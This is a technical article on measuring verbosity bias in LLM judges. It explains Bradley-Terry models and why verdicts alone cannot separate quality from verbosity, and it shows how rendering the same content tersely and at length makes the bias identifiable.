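# Separating Quality from Verbosity in AI Judges by Rendering the Same Content Twice

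## How AI judges compare answers, and how verbosity enters the verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that an evaluator asks to choose the better of two answers. Companies and researchers collect thousands of these choices, called verdicts, to rank chatbots, test new versions of a model, or pick the best few answers out of many. Many judges favour wordiness as well as quality, so when the wordier answer wins, the verdict alone does not show which of the two was the reason. One remedy is to write the same content twice, once tersely and once at length, and have the judge compare the two versions.

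### What an LLM judge does

The practice took its present form in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had three language models grade chatbots' answers. Their standard prompt gives the judge a user's question and two answers, labelled A and B, with instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain itself briefly, and then output A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. An evaluator can instead ask for a score from 1 to 10, ask a yes-or-no question about a single answer, or forbid ties so that the judge has to choose. The discussion below concerns forced choices between two answers.

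Evaluators turned to such judges because the older methods each had a serious drawback. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write that human experts give thorough assessments but are expensive, hard to recruit in large numbers and not always consistent. They add that automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, are cheap and repeatable but do badly on tasks like storytelling, where good answers need not share many words. A language model can assess an answer's meaning and still work at the speed of software. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of about 200 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at roughly 1.4 cents.

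The verdicts also match human opinion fairly well. On MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85 percent of the cases where neither declared a tie, while the experts agreed with one another in 81 percent. (With ties counted, the figures were 66 and 63 percent.) *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes the LLM judge as the dominant method of evaluating language models. However, a judge can agree with people most of the time and still have a systematic bias, which people may share.

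### Verbosity bias

Zheng and colleagues define verbosity bias as a judge's tendency to favour longer answers even when they are less clear, less accurate or otherwise worse than shorter ones. A judge may still be right to prefer a longer answer, for example when it states eight relevant facts and the shorter one states four. It helps to separate an answer's content, the set of statements it makes, from its rendering, the wording in which it makes them, because verbosity bias concerns the rendering.

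To test for verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues devised a "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and placed the rephrased list before the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list that still made only five points. A judge failed if it declared the lengthened answer better. Anthropic's Claude-v1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3 percent), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7 percent).

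The lengthened version of one of these answers, on the central dogma of molecular biology, defined both transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 rated it more comprehensive, and Claude-v1 rated it more in-depth. GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the shorter version. As a control, Zheng and colleagues also gave the judges pairs of identical answers, and the judges correctly returned ties.

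The failure rates are out of date because the three judges are several generations old, and 23 answers is a small sample. The added text was also crude. Padding is redundant wording or plain filler, while elaboration sounds substantial but states no new fact, and a judge may treat the two differently. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini penalised obvious padding but favoured elaboration. The test's design was still sound, because the two versions of each answer had the same content.

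Studies of newer judges appear to disagree about how much length affects the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and used four models to judge the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74 percent of the decided pairs, though the two differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When the summarisers had to redraft until nearly every summary was close to a tenth of its article's length, that share fell to about 57 percent. Norman and colleagues, however, found a correlation below 0.011 between difference in length and verdict for each of 21 judges on MT-bench. They caution that this does not show verbosity bias has ended, because they used only one prompt and one measure. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five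 judges leaned towards longer answers, while one, Claude Sonnet 4, leaned towards concise ones. All five chose the longer answer at least 88 percent of the time when it was more complete.

Measuring a judge's bias towards length requires a model of the verdict with separate terms for quality and verbosity, because win rates for longer answers and correlations with length mix the two. The longer summaries in the first drafts may have won partly because they held more facts, and shortening them may have removed facts as well as words. If a judge prefers longer answers but the longer answers in a benchmark happen to be worse, the two effects can cancel and leave a correlation near zero.

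### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the usual model for paired comparisons in 1952. Statisticians apply it to sports, taste tests and much else. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (Turner and Firth, 2025) states the model in terms of odds. Each competitor has a positive number α, its ability, and the odds that a beats b are α_a / α_b. Odds of 3 mean three wins for every loss, or a 75 percent chance of winning.

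Taking the natural logarithm turns the ratio into a difference. If θ is the logarithm of α, then

log-odds that a beats b = θ_a − θ_b.

For an LLM judge, the competitors are answers and θ is quality, the merit that the evaluator wants to measure. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, positive values mean a is more likely to win, and negative values mean b is. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts log-odds z to a probability along an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If answer a has quality 1.5 and answer b has quality 0.5, the log-odds are 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, the odds are e (about 2.72), and a wins with probability σ(1), or about 73 percent.

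This version has no place for anything except quality. Xu and colleagues add two terms:

log-odds that a beats b = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ,

where a is the answer that the judge sees first.

The presentation covariate x records how an answer is presented, with 0 for a terse rendering and 1 for a verbose one. The bias coefficient c is how much verbosity shifts the log-odds, and it is positive if the judge favours verbose answers and negative if it favours terse ones. When both answers are terse, or both verbose, x_a − x_b is zero and the bias term c(x_a − x_b) drops out. An answer's apparent quality, φ = θ + cx, is its quality θ plus the effect of its presentation.

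The position term κ gives the answer shown first a constant advantage, or a handicap if κ is negative. It works like home advantage in sport. Turner and Firth fit such a term to a set of baseball results and estimate it at 0.3023, which multiplies the home team's odds of winning by e^0.3023, or about 1.35.

Now suppose the better answer, a, is terse and b is verbose, with c = 1.5. The verbosity term contributes 1.5 × (0 − 1) = −1.5, which lowers the log-odds from 1 to −0.5 and a's chance of winning from 73 percent to 38 percent. If the answer shown first also gets an advantage of κ = 0.3, a will probably lose in either order. It wins 45 percent of the time when it comes first (log-odds −0.2) and 31 percent when b does (log-odds −0.8).

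The model simplifies by treating c as the same for every question and κ as the same for every pair, but real judges are less regular. Zarei and colleagues found that the favoured position depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout they tried, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. An estimate of κ therefore describes a judge together with a prompt, and it would be prudent to read an estimate of c the same way.

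### What verdicts can and cannot settle

An evaluator does not know θ, c or κ and has to infer them from the judge's verdicts. The standard tool is the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to those verdicts when its parameters are set to particular values. Values that make the verdicts more probable fit better.

Suppose a judge compares a and b ten times and picks a seven times. If the log-odds of picking a are 1, each choice of a has probability 0.731; if they are 0, it has probability 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities of the ten verdicts shows that the data are about 2.2 times as probable under log-odds of 1 as under log-odds of 0. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, so that evidence from separate verdicts adds up. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A difference of one nat means that one value makes the data e, or about 2.72, times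 as probable as the other, and a difference of 0 nats means that both fit the data equally well. The ten verdicts favour log-odds of 1 by 0.8 nats. A hundred verdicts with the same seven-to-three split would favour it by 8 nats, a factor of nearly 3,000.

More verdicts help here because the uncertainty comes from random error. Judges' verdicts vary from one run to the next. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini reversed 8 percent of its verdicts at a setting that lets its output vary. If a judge's true probability of picking a is 73 percent, a's observed share of wins will typically miss that figure by about 4 percentage points in 100 independent verdicts, and by less than half a point in 10,000. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) says that statistical problems in general may be severe in small samples but shrink as observations accumulate.

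Some uncertainty does not shrink with more data of the same kind. If an instrument reports only the sum of two numbers, u + v, with a little noise in each reading, a thousand readings might establish that the sum is 10 to several decimal places. But even a million readings would not show whether the numbers are 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or −90 and 100. Every pair with the same sum gives the readings the same probability, so the readings provide 0 nats of evidence for one pair over another. A single noisy reading of u alone would do more to distinguish the pairs.

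Statisticians would say that the sum is identified but the two numbers are not. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states the condition formally, requiring that any two states of the world that would produce the same distribution of data also agree on the quantity. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949, separated identification from random error by supposing that the investigator already knows the full probability distribution of the observations. Whatever remains unknown after that is a problem of identification, and solving it requires a different kind of data rather than a larger sample. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the example of missing outcomes, where a larger sample adds new observations but also more missing ones.

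In the Bradley-Terry model, no set of verdicts can determine the overall level of θ, because adding 5 to every answer's quality leaves all the differences unchanged. This is harmless, since ranking requires only the differences. By convention, analysts set one competitor's score to zero and measure the rest from there. Turner and Firth do this with four statistics journals, which they compare by how often each cites the others. With *Biometrika* at zero, the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* scores −0.48. Setting the latter to zero instead gives *Biometrika* a score of +0.48 and leaves the predictions unchanged.

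Repeating a comparison mainly shows how stable a verdict is. Norman and colleagues tested several judges, including Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Its verdicts on repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992, but the share of wins for one position was 19 percentage points from an even split. They detected this position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

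In the worked example, the log-odds for a were −0.2 with a in first place and −0.8 with a in second. Swapping the order changes only the position, so half the difference between these values is κ, 0.3. Their midpoint, −0.5, is the sum of the quality gap of 1 and the verbosity effect of −1.5. The swap cannot separate the two, because a quality gap of −0.5 with no verbosity bias would give the same midpoint, and so would a quality gap of zero with c = 0.5. Xu and colleagues prove that adding comparisons with other answers cannot separate them either, as long as each answer has its own quality and one fixed rendering.

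## Why verdicts alone cannot separate quality from verbosity bias

Suppose again that a terse answer, A, is better than a verbose answer, B, by 1, and that c = 1.5. We give A quality 2 and B quality 1, and set κ to zero to simplify the arithmetic. The log-odds that B beats A are −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the judge prefers B with probability 0.62.

Two wrong guesses predict the same 0.62. The first is that the judge has no verbosity bias (c = 0) and B is better than A (θ_B = 2.5), which gives log-odds of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The second is that the judge is heavily biased (c = 3) and B is poor (θ_B = −0.5), which gives −0.5 − 2 + 3 = 0.5. B is better than A by 0.5 under the first guess but worse by 2.5 under the second.

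Comparisons with other answers do not narrow the choice. Add a terse answer C with quality 0 and a verbose answer D with quality −0.5:

| Answer | Rendering | True quality (c = 1.5) | Quality if c = 0 | Quality if c = 3 | Apparent quality φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | terse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | verbose | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| C | terse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | verbose | −0.5 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

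All three sets of qualities predict the same verdicts for all six pairs. For example, the log-odds that D beats C are 1 in every case (−0.5 − 0 + 1.5, 1 − 0 + 0 and −2 − 0 + 3). Each new answer adds comparisons, but it also adds an unknown quality that can offset any change in c.

The true order of the four answers is A, B, C, D. With c = 0 it becomes B, A, D, C, and with c = 3 it becomes A, C, B, D. A ranks above C and B above D in all three orders, because the verbosity term drops out when both answers have the same kind of rendering. Verdicts therefore determine the order among the terse answers and among the verbose ones, but they do not determine one number, how far to shift one group relative to the other.

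### The general proof

Xu and colleagues prove that this happens with any set of answers. Choose any number δ, and replace

θ_i by θ_i + δx_i for every answer i, and c by c − δ.

The log-odds that a beats b become

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ.

The qualities now contribute an extra δ(x_a − x_b), and the bias term contributes an extra −δ(x_a − x_b). These cancel, leaving the original log-odds, θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ. No verdict's probability changes, so the likelihood does not change. In the example, δ = 1.5 turns the true values into the column for c = 0, and δ = −1.5 turns them into the column for c = 3.

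Because δ can be any number, verdicts cannot determine even the sign of c. With δ = 2.5, c becomes −1 and B's quality becomes 3.5, so the same verdicts now fit a judge that dislikes verbosity. The result also holds if the covariate is a word count instead of 0 or 1. The proof does not depend on the logistic curve, since the log-odds themselves stay the same. The cancellation happens within each comparison, so the result does not depend on which pairs the judge compares or how often. Xu and colleagues checked the verdicts of real judges and found the likelihood exactly as flat as the proof requires.

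Adding a second judge does not solve the problem. Suppose two judges respond to the same qualities but have different bias coefficients, c₁ and c₂. Subtracting δ from both coefficients and adding δx_i to each quality leaves both judges' verdicts unchanged. The evaluator could learn the difference c₁ − c₂, but could not find either coefficient without already knowing the other.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour models from its own family. In its example, two families each supply one judge and one model to be assessed. Every comparison is even if the models are equally good and the judges are unbiased, but also if one model is better by 1 and each judge has a family bias that exactly offsets the gap. A judge from a third family can distinguish the two cases because neither model belongs to its family, so its family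 bias cannot affect the comparison. For verbosity, the equivalent would be a judge already known to have c = 0.

### The design matrix, and why position is different

Statisticians often check identification with a design matrix, a table with one row for each comparison and one column for each unknown. In an answer's column, the entry is +1 if the judge sees that answer first, −1 if it sees it second and 0 if the answer is absent. The column for c contains x_a − x_b, and the column for κ always contains 1. Four of the possible rows for the example are:

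| Comparison | A | B | C | D | c | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B first, A second | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| A first, B second | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| B first, D second | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| D first, C second | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In every row, the entry for c equals the sum of the entries for B and D, the two verbose answers. The column for c is therefore redundant, and adding more rows would not change that. The only other redundancy is that the four answer columns always sum to zero, which is harmless because the overall level of θ is arbitrary.

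The rank of a matrix is the number of columns left after removing the redundant ones. The matrix here has six columns and a rank of four. Xu and colleagues used pools of 30 answers, which give 32 columns: 30 for quality, one for c and one for κ. They computed a rank of 30.

*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) shows that, with one competitor's score fixed at zero, a model with n other scores and p covariate coefficients is identified when its matrix has rank n + p. For 30 answers with terms for verbosity and position, the required rank is 29 + 2 = 31, but the matrix has rank 30.

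The position term κ, by contrast, is identified when the evaluator collects both orders of each pair, as Xu and colleagues did. The first two rows of the table show the same pair in opposite orders. Swapping the order reverses the sign of every answer's entry, and so of any combination of those entries, but the entry for κ stays at +1. No combination of the answer columns can therefore reproduce the κ column.

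A badly arranged set of comparisons could still make κ impossible to estimate. If every comparison paired a terse answer with a verbose one and showed the terse answer first, the column for κ would equal the sum of the terse answers' columns. A preference for the first slot would then be indistinguishable from higher quality in every terse answer.

The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static covariates, which stay the same in all of a competitor's comparisons, from dynamic ones, which vary between comparisons. The competitors' scores can absorb the effects of static covariates, while dynamic covariates help separate a competitor's merit from other influences. Position is dynamic, but verbosity is static as long as each answer has only one rendering.

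### What win-counting converges on

The simplest approach is to ignore verbosity and either rank answers by their wins or fit a Bradley-Terry model with quality alone. With κ at zero, the log-odds that a beats b are φ_a − φ_b, the difference in apparent quality. The quality-only model can match these log-odds only if its scores have the same differences, so as verdicts accumulate, its scores converge on φ rather than θ, up to an arbitrary constant. In the example, they converge on 2 for A, 2.5 for B, 0 for C and 1 for D.

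Xu and colleagues prove this for Thurstone's model, an older model similar to Bradley-Terry that uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. Their proof works because a larger gap between two scores always means a higher probability of winning. The win rates therefore determine the gaps, and the naive model has to reproduce those gaps.

A strong position bias complicates the result slightly. Many evaluators show each pair in both orders and average the results, which removes the advantage of either slot, but Liu and colleagues show that the averaged verdicts vary too little with differences in quality. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90 percent of the time, a model without a position term estimates the judge's sensitivity to quality at about 36 percent of the true value when those differences are small. The answer with the higher φ still wins more than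 half of the averaged verdicts, so the ranking follows φ if every answer meets every other equally often.

The naive ranking reverses two answers when the worse one is verbose and the gap in quality is smaller than c, which is 1.5 in the example. A is better than B by 1 and C is better than D by 0.5, so the ranking reverses both pairs. It orders A and D correctly because A is better by 2.5.

How much this matters depends on how many answers the evaluator wants to keep. Xu and colleagues measure the harm with top-k recall, the share of the true top k answers that a method returns. If the evaluator wants only the best of the four answers, they get B instead of A, and recall is 0. If they want the best two, they get A and B in the wrong order, but recall is 1. If they want the best three, they get D instead of C, and recall is two-thirds.

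Further verdicts would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong order. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that when a judge is systematically biased, more comparisons narrow the confidence interval without correcting the biased estimate.

### What a "debiased" score reports

Even if we put c back into the model and estimate it along with the qualities, the likelihood has no single best value of c, so a program that searches for one will stop at a point that depends on where it started. In practice, most programs add a ridge penalty, which penalises large parameter values and guarantees a finite solution. This is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. But as Liu and colleagues note, when different parameter values make identical predictions, the penalty, not the data, determines which values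 the program returns.

Xu and colleagues derive what the penalty selects. Give each quality θ_i a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, and give c a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ². The penalty is then

(λ/2) Σ θ_i² + c² / (2τ²).

Suppose the verdicts determine φ except for its overall level. Every solution that fits them then has the form θ_i = φ_i − cx_i + α, where α is an arbitrary constant. These solutions all fit equally well, so the program returns the one with the smallest penalty.

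For any given c, the best α is the one that makes the qualities average zero. With bars for averages across the answers, this gives

θ_i = (φ_i − φ̄) − c(x_i − x̄).

Substituting this into the penalty and setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

λ Σ (φ_i − φ̄)(x_i − x̄) = c [λ Σ (x_i − x̄)² + τ⁻²].

The first sum is N times the covariance of φ and x, and the second is N times the variance of x, where N is the number of answers. The estimate is therefore

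ĉ = λN Cov(φ, x) / (λN Var(x) + τ⁻²).

This is the formula for a regression of apparent quality on verbosity, with some shrinkage towards zero. It attributes to bias whatever part of apparent quality varies with verbosity, which is correct only if true quality does not vary with verbosity.

Because φ = θ + cx, the covariance in the numerator is Cov(θ, x) + c Var(x). Take 30 answers, half of them verbose, so that Var(x) = 0.25, and let λ = 1, τ⁻² = 0.1 and the true c = 1.5. If quality is unrelated to verbosity, Cov(θ, x) = 0 and

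ĉ = 30 × 0.375 / (30 × 0.25 + 0.1) = 11.25 / 7.6 = 1.48,

which is almost exactly right. If Cov(θ, x) = 0.2, then

ĉ = 30 × 0.575 / 7.6 = 17.25 / 7.6 = 2.27.

A covariance of 0.2 means the verbose answers are better by 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 on average. The estimate counts nearly all of that 0.8 as bias, so the "debiased" scores place the verbose answers 0.77 too low relative to the terse ones. In both cases, the correction makes the average verbose answer score almost the same as the average terse answer, whether or not they are equally good.

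For the four answers A to D, the estimate is too low this time. Their apparent qualities average 1.75 for the verbose pair and 1 for the terse pair. With the same priors, the formula gives ĉ = 0.68, less than half the true 1.5, because the terse answers happen to be better on average. Subtracting 0.68 from the verbose answers puts A at 2, B at 1.82, D at 0.32 and C at 0. The correction restores A to first place but still wrongly ranks D above C.

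The estimate also depends on the width the evaluator chooses for the prior on c. In the case where ĉ was 1.48, narrowing the prior by raising τ⁻² from 0.1 to 7.5 lowers the estimate to 0.75, and raising it to 100 lowers the estimate to 0.10, with no change in the verdicts. Choosing a narrow prior means assuming that the judge is nearly unbiased and counting the difference between verbose and terse answers as quality, so a low estimate is not evidence that the judge is unbiased. Xu and colleagues also tried setting τ from the data, but this only selects among the same assumptions, and it gave no consistent improvement over a fixed value.

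The verdicts move the estimate of c from its prior mean of 0 to 1.48 only because the prior links c to φ, which the verdicts determine. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls a parameter non-identifiable if, once the other parameters are given, the data do not change its distribution. The parameter c meets this definition because more verdicts would add no information about it once φ is known.

The model's uncertainty about c can also mislead. With φ known and the priors above, c has a standard deviation of 1/√7.6, or 0.36. When Cov(θ, x) is 0.2, the model's 95 percent interval for c runs from about 1.56 to 2.98, which excludes the true value of 1.5. More verdicts would not widen or move this interval. With the same covariance but 300 answers instead of 30, it would shrink to about 2.07 to 2.52.

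Other methods make the same assumption in a different form. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, identify their model by requiring each competitor's intrinsic score to be uncorrelated with its recorded features. This gives the formula above without shrinkage, so the estimates would be 1.5 and 2.3 instead of 1.48 and 2.27. The requirement suits their purpose because they define the intrinsic score as the part that the features do not explain. They mention basketball teams, whose features might include three-point shooting. Shooting well is part of being a good team, so nobody would subtract it as a bias. An evaluator who subtracts the effect of verbosity makes the stronger claim that verbose answers deserve none of the credit attributed to their verbosity.

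Katoch and colleagues fit a length coefficient to GPT-4's judgments on MT-bench and obtain +0.163, with a 95 percent interval from 0.058 to 0.268. They conclude that the judge prefers longer responses "irrespective of content quality". Their model assigns one ability score to each chatbot rather than a quality to each answer. Since a chatbot's answers vary in length, the invariance proof does not apply directly, and the data do carry information about the coefficient. But the coefficient measures pure bias only if length and quality are unrelated among answers from the same chatbot, and a chatbot's longer answers may also be its better ones.

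### When the assumption pays

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on fifteen judges, using answers whose quality they controlled. Each answer was an overview of the Moon made of six statements from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In each pool of 30 answers, half were terse and half had an authoritative-sounding clause with no new facts after each statement. The researchers redrew which answers were padded until the correlation between padding and quality was below 0.12 in either direction.

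Five answers in each pool were fully correct. The judges compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per pool. Recall is the share of the five correct answers that ranked in the top five.

| Judge | Pools | ĉ | κ̂ | Recall, naive | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | +0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | +1.08 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
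| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | +1.32 | −1.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | −2.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | +1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | +0.32 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
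| Gemini-2.5-pro | 1 | +0.22 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | +1.74 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the first five judges, all of them cheap models. Seven of the others, including the most capable, already found all five correct answers, so the correction could not raise their recall. Most of these seven were tested on only one to three pools, which is too few to show that they are free of bias. Recall rose slightly for Phi-4 and fell slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B was too weak to recognise good answers with or without the correction.

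Only the gains for Llama and Qwen were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.010 and 0.016 after adjusting for the testing of five judges. The researchers used an exact permutation test, which swaps the "naive" and "corrected" labels within pools and measures how often chance alone would produce a gain as large as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 with five pools and 0.25 with three, so the test could not have found a significant gain for DeepSeek-chat, GPT-4o-mini or Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, however large the effect.

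Treating each of the five judges as a single observation, Xu and colleagues found an average gain of 0.24 (p = 0.0005). This result is less decisive than it looks, because the judges saw many of the same answers and the test left out the ten judges with little bias or little ability.

Two simpler methods help explain the gains. Showing each pair in both orders and taking a majority vote gave the five biased judges an average recall of 0.61, the same as the naive method, because swapping the order does not correct for verbosity bias. Fitting the naive scores first and then subtracting the part that length predicts gave 0.85, the same as the full correction. This is expected because the formula for ĉ is itself a regression of the naive scores on verbosity.

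The correction assumes that verbosity and quality are unrelated, and it worked in these pools because the researchers had designed them to make that almost true. The same was true of a second test with statements about Python and algorithms, where Llama's recall rose from 0.46 to 0.72 over ten pools. Neither test shows that the assumption holds for ordinary answers. Even when it does hold, the correction can lower recall if the judge is unbiased. With a simulated judge that had no bias, estimating the unnecessary coefficient reduced recall from 0.86 to 0.79.

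Xu and colleagues also tried the correction on two existing datasets in which longer answers tended to be better. One of them, SummEval, contains machine-written summaries of 100 news articles, with 16 summaries per article. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 (*WIDAR*, 2022) on relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence (*SummEval*, 2020). Xu and colleagues used the average human score as the measure of quality and word count as the covariate. Longer summaries tended to have higher human scores, so the correction removed real quality along with any bias. Over 20 articles, recall fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

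Nectar, the second dataset, has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, according to The Decoder's *Starling 7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. GPT-4 ranked the responses, and Xu and colleagues used its rankings as the ground truth. The correction reduced the recall of the top two responses from 0.58 to 0.52. This result is harder to interpret than the one for SummEval because GPT-4 rewards detail, so some of the apparent loss may come from removing a bias that the judge shared with GPT-4.

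Whether the method helps depends mainly on how strongly quality and verbosity are correlated. When the researchers tested it on simulated judges, the benefit fell steadily as the correlation rose and eventually became a loss. The break-even point was between about 0.4 and 0.6 in most of their settings, but it fell as low as 0.22 when the bias was weak or the pool had only 15 answers.

The more biased the judge, the more error the correction can introduce and still be an improvement. In the earlier example with Cov(θ, x) = 0.2, the uncorrected scores put verbose answers 1.5 too high and the corrected scores put them 0.77 too low, so the correction still reduced the error. If c had been only 0.5, the correction would have increased the error, from 0.5 too high to about 0.8 too low. In the simulations, the break-even correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.60 as the true c rose from 0.5 to 3.

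An evaluator cannot tell from the verdicts which side of the break-even point a set of answers is on, because computing the correlation requires knowing the answers' true qualities. The evaluator needs outside information, such as a few trusted anchors whose correct verdicts are known, or comparisons in which verbosity varies while quality stays the same.

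## How two renderings of one content reveal the bias

In the example, the judge saw A only in a terse rendering and B only in a verbose one. Suppose the evaluator writes the two missing renderings, a verbose A and a terse B, without adding or removing any facts. Both renderings of A then have quality 2, and both renderings of B have quality 1. With c = 1.5 and κ = 0, the apparent qualities are 2 for terse A, 3.5 for verbose A, 1 for terse B and 2.5 for verbose B.

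When the judge compares the two versions of A, the quality terms cancel. The log-odds that verbose A beats terse A are (2 − 2) + 1.5(1 − 0) = 1.5, which equals c, so verbose A wins 82 percent of the time. The two versions of B give the same result, although B is a worse answer.

The two wrong guesses from before (c = 0 with B's quality at 2.5, and c = 3 with B's quality at −0.5) no longer fit. The table gives the log-odds that the first-named rendering wins:

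| Comparison | Truth (c = 1.5) | If c = 0 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose B against terse A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Verbose A against terse A | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Verbose B against terse B | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Terse A against terse B | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Verbose A against verbose B | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Verbose A against terse B | 2.5 | −0.5 | 5.5 |

The guesses match the truth only in the first row, the comparison the judge had already made. If verbose A wins 82 of 100 independent comparisons with terse A, those verdicts favour c = 1.5 over c = 0 by 22 nats and over c = 3 by 12 nats. Once c is known, the evaluator can subtract 1.5 from the 0.5 in the first row, which shows that B is worse than A by 1.

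The new verdicts reveal the bias only if the two versions of A are known to be equally good. If an analyst gave each of the four renderings its own quality parameter, the invariance from the previous section would apply to four answers instead of two. Verbose A might then win because the judge is biased or because it is better by 1.5. The evaluator rules out the second explanation by controlling how the rewriting is done.

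### The general proof

The earlier invariance replaced each quality θ_i with θ_i + δx_i and c with c − δ. In a paired rendering design, both renderings of content k share one parameter θ_k. To compensate for the change in c, θ_k would have to rise by 0 for the terse rendering (x = 0) and by δ for the verbose one (x = 1), which is possible only if δ = 0. Xu and colleagues give this argument for any two renderings with different values of x. If x were a word count, for example, renderings of 80 and 200 words would require 80δ = 200δ, so δ would again have to be zero.

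This closes one escape route, and a little algebra closes the rest. Suppose some other values θ′, c′ and κ′ predict the same log-odds for every comparison. Within any one content, showing the verbose rendering first and then the terse one first gives

c′ + κ′ = c + κ,

−c′ + κ′ = −c + κ.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives c′ = c, and adding them gives κ′ = κ. The verbosity and position terms in a comparison between contents k and l are therefore the same under both sets of values, so θ′_k − θ′_l = θ_k − θ_l. The two sets of qualities can differ only by a constant added to every quality, which does not affect the ranking.

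The design matrix shows the same thing. It now has one column per content instead of one per answer:

| Comparison | A | B | c | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose A first, terse A second | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Terse A first, verbose A second | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Verbose B first, terse A second | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Terse B first, terse A second | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

In the top two rows, the columns for A and B contain only zeros but the column for c does not, so no combination of the content columns can reproduce the column for c. The matrix has four columns but a rank of three, only because the columns for A and B sum to zero. In their paired pools, Xu and colleagues used 15 contents with two renderings each, which gives 17 columns and a rank of 16, the 14 + 2 required for identification.

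The proof needs two renderings of only one content. If c is the same for all contents, an evaluator with 30 answers could rewrite one of them and determine c for the whole set, though any peculiarity of that answer would then affect every correction. The two renderings also don't have to be compared with each other. The judge can instead compare each version of B with terse A. B's log-odds of winning will be −1 when it is terse and 0.5 when it is verbose, which is again a difference of 1.5.

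### Separating verbosity from position

With a position bias of κ = 0.4 added to the example, the order in which the judge sees the two renderings matters. When the verbose rendering comes first, the log-odds that the first-shown answer wins are 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, a probability of 0.87. When the terse rendering comes first, they are −1.5 + 0.4 = −1.1, a probability of 0.25. Half the difference between the two values is the bias coefficient, and half the sum is the position term:

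c = (1.9 − (−1.1)) / 2 = 1.5,

κ = (1.9 + (−1.1)) / 2 = 0.4.

An evaluator who always showed the verbose rendering first would learn only that c + κ = 1.9. The judge might have a verbosity bias of 1.9 and no position bias, or the reverse.

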